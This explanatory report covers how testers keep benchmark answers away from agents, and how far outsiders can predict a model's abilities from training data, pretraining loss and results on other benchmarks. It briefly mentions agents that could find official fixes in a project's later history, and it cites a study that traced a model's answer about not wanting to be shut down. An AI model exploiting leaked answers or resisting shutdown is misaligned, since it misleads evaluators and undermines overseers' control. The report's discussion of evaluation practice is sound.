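When a test uses old tasks, the answers are often available to the agent. An agent repairing a program might find the official fix in the project's later history, so Epoch AI deletes that history and blocks internet access. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes similar changes to that benchmark. A company testing an agent on past requests should likewise restore its records to their state when each request arrived, before anyone had replied.

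Keeping tasks private lowers the risk that they enter a model's training data. Cognition does not plan to publish FrontierCode's original tasks, and Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private. Epoch AI withholds 3 of the 25 programs in MirrorCode, a benchmark of long coding tasks. If the public and private parts are equally difficult, a much higher score on the public part suggests that the model was trained on it or something like it. Private tasks still reach the developer when a tester sends them to a commercial model, so the tester needs an agreement that the developer won't train on them. Requests that arrived after the model's release are even safer, since the model can't have been trained on them.

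The tester should also change the form of each task without changing the work. A refund request could arrive as a short message, a long complaint or a forwarded chain of emails, with different names and amounts. The tester could rename the tools too, since agents can depend on the interface they trained in. If success falls sharply on versions that staff find equally easy, the original score depended partly on a familiar form. Running every version several times will show whether the agent fails at particular kinds of request or unpredictably. The company can send the kinds it fails at to a person, but if failures are unpredictable, someone has to check all of the agent's work.

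## Can capabilities be predicted from training data that outsiders cannot see?

Outsiders can often predict roughly how good a model will be overall, but they are much worse at predicting which tasks it will fail. Even when the broad makeup of the training data is public, knowing it improves predictions only modestly. The practice tasks used in reinforcement learning have a large effect on a commercial model's abilities, and developers keep almost all of them secret.

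### Predicting scores from a known mix

Models with published training details show how well prediction can work. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) covers 92 open base models, mostly released between 2019 and 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion weights. It records each model's design, the number of training tokens, and the share of the data that came from sources such as web pages, code and books. A statistical program learned to predict benchmark scores, first from size and token count alone and then with the other details added. The table gives its average error, in percentage points, on models left out of the fitting.

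| Benchmark | Always guessing the median score | Size and token count | With other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short Python exercises) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Most of the predictive power on MMLU and GSM8K came from model size and token count. Across all the benchmarks, the extra details reduced the remaining error by between 3% and 28%. Some of that reduction came from features of the models' design rather than from data, though most of those features had minor effects. Liu and colleagues also picked the details that reduced the error most, so the improvement may be slightly smaller on new models.

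The share of code was the most useful detail about the data. Models trained on more than about 20% to 25% code did better on HumanEval but worse on language tests, and a share of 15% to 25% seemed the best compromise. Models that produced more web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

These are correlations, and a developer who uses a lot of code may also do other things differently. Liu and colleagues therefore trained several small models on different mixes of data. The results largely agreed with the predictions about code, but one measure of truthfulness did not fall steadily as the share of web text rose.

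With an average error of seven points on a Python test, the predictions can separate strong models from weak ones, but a company couldn't rely on them to judge whether a model can repair its billing software. The categories are also very broad, so two models trained on 20% code could have learned from entirely different programming languages. The study covered only base models, so it can't show how well anyone could predict an agent's abilities after post-training.

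### Tracing an answer to its sources

Researchers who have both the weights and the training text can look for the documents that contributed most to an answer. Retraining the model without each document in turn would cost far too much, so they use influence functions to estimate the effect. Let θ stand for the weights, f for the log-probability of the answer, and L(z) for the loss on document z. If training gave z slightly more weight, f would change in proportion to

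influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

∇L(z) describes how the document's loss changes with the weights, and ∇f(θ) describes how the answer's log-probability changes with them. H measures how sharply the total training loss curves, and so how strongly the rest of the data limits a change in the weights. Suppose a model has a single weight, with ∇f = 2, H = 4 and ∇L = −3. The influence is then −2 × (1/4) × (−3) = 1.5, so more emphasis on this document in training would make the answer more likely.

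In a real model, H has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers have to approximate it. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes how the company did this for models with up to 52 billion weights. When a model with 810 million weights generated an answer about not wanting to be shut down, the most influential training passages shared phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant. For the largest model, the most influential passages were about related ideas, such as survival and AIs with humanlike emotions.

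A small fraction of the training data accounted for most of the influence on a typical answer, but no single passage had enough influence to explain a whole sentence, so the models did not seem to be copying passages word for word. Ruis and colleagues used similar methods to reach the finding, described earlier, that mathematical answers depend on documents showing a procedure.

An influence score estimates the effect of a small change to one document. It doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed a whole subject from the training data, since the model might then learn the same thing from other documents. Anthropic's study covered only pretrained models, so it did not trace any behaviour to a reinforcement learning task.

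OLMoTrace, a simpler text-matching tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds long passages of an Olmo model's answer that also appear word for word in its training data. A match proves that the training data contained the passage, but not that the model learned the answer there, because common phrases occur in many documents. Finding no match is even weaker evidence, because the data may contain the same answer in another form. Spiesberger and colleagues found a function in Olmo 3's data that used different code to do the same job as a test answer, and a search for identical text would have missed it.

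Both methods start from an answer the model has already given, so they are better at explaining behaviour than predicting it. Both also need access to the training data, so outsiders can't use them on most commercial models.

### Predicting from a single number

Pretraining loss measures how well a base model predicts text, and a developer can publish it without revealing the training data. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of this loss going back to GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. If that is right, loss should track capability closely.

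OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, using files kept out of training. This loss is also called log-perplexity, and lower values are better (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Raising e to minus the loss gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model assigns to the correct token, which is about 37%, 40% and 47% for these three models.

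Small differences in prediction loss accompanied very large differences in ability, and nobody could have inferred those abilities from the loss figures beforehand. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

One reason is that loss is an average over all the text. Suppose that material about hacking makes up one token in 10,000, and that leaving it out of training raises the loss on those tokens from 1 to 3. The overall loss rises by 2/10,000, or 0.0002, which would be too small to see in OpenAI's figures. Yet the model might lack most of the specialised knowledge of the subject that it would otherwise have had.

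#### Similar loss, different ability

Loss also leaves out everything a model learns in post-training. Anthropic's chief science officer made this objection in Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists examples from that article:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
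| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The capability scores combine results from many benchmarks and closely resemble the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which o3 scores 147.1. The ECI's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of the tasks that METR estimated a model could complete. At that rate, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 would mean tasks about 21 times as long.

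GPT-4.5 predicted text noticeably better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Someone who knew everything about the two models' pretraining data could therefore have badly underestimated o3. The comparison doesn't show which practice tasks mattered, or how much of the gain came from better tasks and how much from more training on them. It also doesn't show that reinforcement learning created new abilities, since GPT-4o's base model may already have produced many of the solutions occasionally. Some of the gain may also reflect o3's long reasoning before it answers, or practice tasks that resembled the benchmarks.

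Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this effect in 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The fitted equation has the form

ECI = a − b × loss + 6.9 × years

where b is positive and "years" refers to the model's release date. Together, loss and release date explained 90% of the variation in scores, so they are good predictors of general ability. But a newer model scored 6.9 points higher for each year that separated it from an older one with the same loss. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that pace (52%, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%) did not depend on lower loss. The release date stands in for better post-training and anything else that improved over time, and the equation can't separate them.

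#### The sudden fall in 2026

METR researchers Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. METR now estimates that the decline became four to ten times as fast, depending on how the lines are fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

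If loss determined capability, benchmark scores should have accelerated at the same time, but they did not on ECI or on METR's own index. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers, and that getting better at this can raise scores while loss hardly changes. Techkoll notes that this is a hypothesis in a research note that had less review than METR's full reports. The hypothesis would fit OpenAI's history, since loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while reasoning models made rapid progress on benchmarks.

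The acceleration may also partly reflect OpenAI catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. If so, the steep line is a poor guide to how fast loss will fall next.

#### Problems with comparing loss

Loss figures from different companies are not directly comparable, because each company tests on its own code and models split text into tokens differently. If two models each have a total loss of 90 on the same file, one that splits it into 100 tokens has an average loss of 0.9 per token, and one that splits it into 80 has an average of 1.125. OpenAI changed how it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this.

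Critics also pointed out that newer models train more heavily on code, which could lower their loss on code without making them better at other things. Ivanov's results make this less worrying, because they hardly changed when he used web text or other material instead of code. A developer could still deliberately distort a model's loss. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text, however capable it was.

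### What developers disclose

Pachocki writes that OpenAI hesitated to publish even its loss figures because they give competitors a clearer picture of its position. Companies have a stronger reason to hide their training data, because competitors could copy it and copyright holders could use it in court.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies out of 100 on what they make public. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the researchers had changed some of the questions. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

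The European Union's AI Act requires companies that have released a new general-purpose model there since August 2025 to publish a summary of its training content. Companies with older models have until August 2027. In the European Commission's template, companies list the main public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text, and state whether they trained on users' data or on text from other AI models. The template covers post-training as well as pretraining.

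The summary mainly helps copyright holders and others find out whether a company used their material, and it is too coarse for predicting capabilities. A company only has to report the amount of text as one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens would fall in the same range as a collection a thousandth of that size. A list of domains also doesn't show how often the developer repeated each document, which can determine whether a model learns a rare fact.

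Neither the index nor the summaries give outsiders a list of the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning. These tasks consist of more than text, and a company can generate thousands of versions of a simulated bookkeeping office without using outside documents. To predict how an agent will do in a real accounts department, a tester would want to know how many such tasks it practised, in which harnesses, and what the scoring program rewarded.

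Even a full inventory of the training data would not be enough to predict a model's capabilities. Zhang and colleagues found that the same practice tasks can help one model and do nothing for another, depending on what each could already do. A tester would also need the base model's success rate on those tasks, and most companies don't release their base models.

### Predicting from other tests

Outsiders can predict some results without any information about training, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, which has the general form

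expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (C − d)))

Here C is the model's overall capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and s describes how quickly scores rise as capability increases. When C equals d, the expected score is 50%. Researchers can estimate C from a model's results on some benchmarks, then use another benchmark's curve to predict the model's score on it.

Results that differ from the prediction are the most informative. Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as the overall score. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is better at mathematics than its general level would suggest. Such differences make up a model's capability profile, and a marked strength or weakness may be a clue to what the developer included in training or left out.

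### Working backwards from Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had an unusually large gap between its strong results on general benchmarks and its weak results on cybersecurity. The Decoder's explanation is that K3 may have learned largely from Claude models' outputs, which contain little advanced hacking. Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation.

The tests did not measure where K3's training data came from, so the explanation relies on both the profile and accusations from the US government. In September 2026, in addition to the science adviser's accusation against Moonshot, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported that month in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. Reuters later reported, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*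 (November 2026), that two people familiar with Chinese developers called distillation one of several factors in the developers' progress.

Distillation could explain K3's weakness at hacking, but so could other choices by Moonshot. It may have given K3 few hacking tasks to practise on, or deliberately removed hacking material. K3's general scores may also overstate its ability. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks, and if Moonshot did so only for the general ones, K3 would look weak at hacking by comparison.

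Bayes' rule shows how much the profile should change an observer's mind. Suppose the observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that K3 learned mainly from Claude. Suppose also that the weakness in hacking would have an 80% chance of appearing if that were true and a 50% chance if it were not. After seeing the profile, the observer should believe in distillation with a probability of

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 62%

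These numbers are invented, but they show why a weakness with several common explanations is only modest evidence for any one of them.

The profile was also a poor guide to Moonshot's next model. K3.1 Pro was far better at hacking than K3, even though Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from its training. More post-training had apparently supplied most of the skill K3 was missing. This is consistent with K3 having lacked suitable practice, but it does not show whether K3 had learned from Claude.

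Outsiders can learn more about the data when they have the base model. Liu and colleagues prompted base models with only a start-of-text marker, had each one write 5,000 to 10,000 passages, and sorted the passages by type. The share of web-like passages closely tracked the share of web text in the documented training data (correlation 0.92). This works because a base model reproduces the mix of text it was trained on. The method would be much less reliable for a finished assistant, because post-training changes what a model writes. It also reveals only broad categories of training text, so it can't show whether a particular company's model wrote some of that text.

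An investigator would need more specific evidence to establish distillation. Records showing that Moonshot had sent Claude millions of suitable requests would be much stronger evidence than a benchmark profile, though they would not show how much K3 had gained from the answers. Unusual mistakes that K3 shares with Claude but not with other models would also help, but they could have an innocent explanation. People post Claude's answers on public websites, and any company that collects web text for pretraining will pick some of them up.
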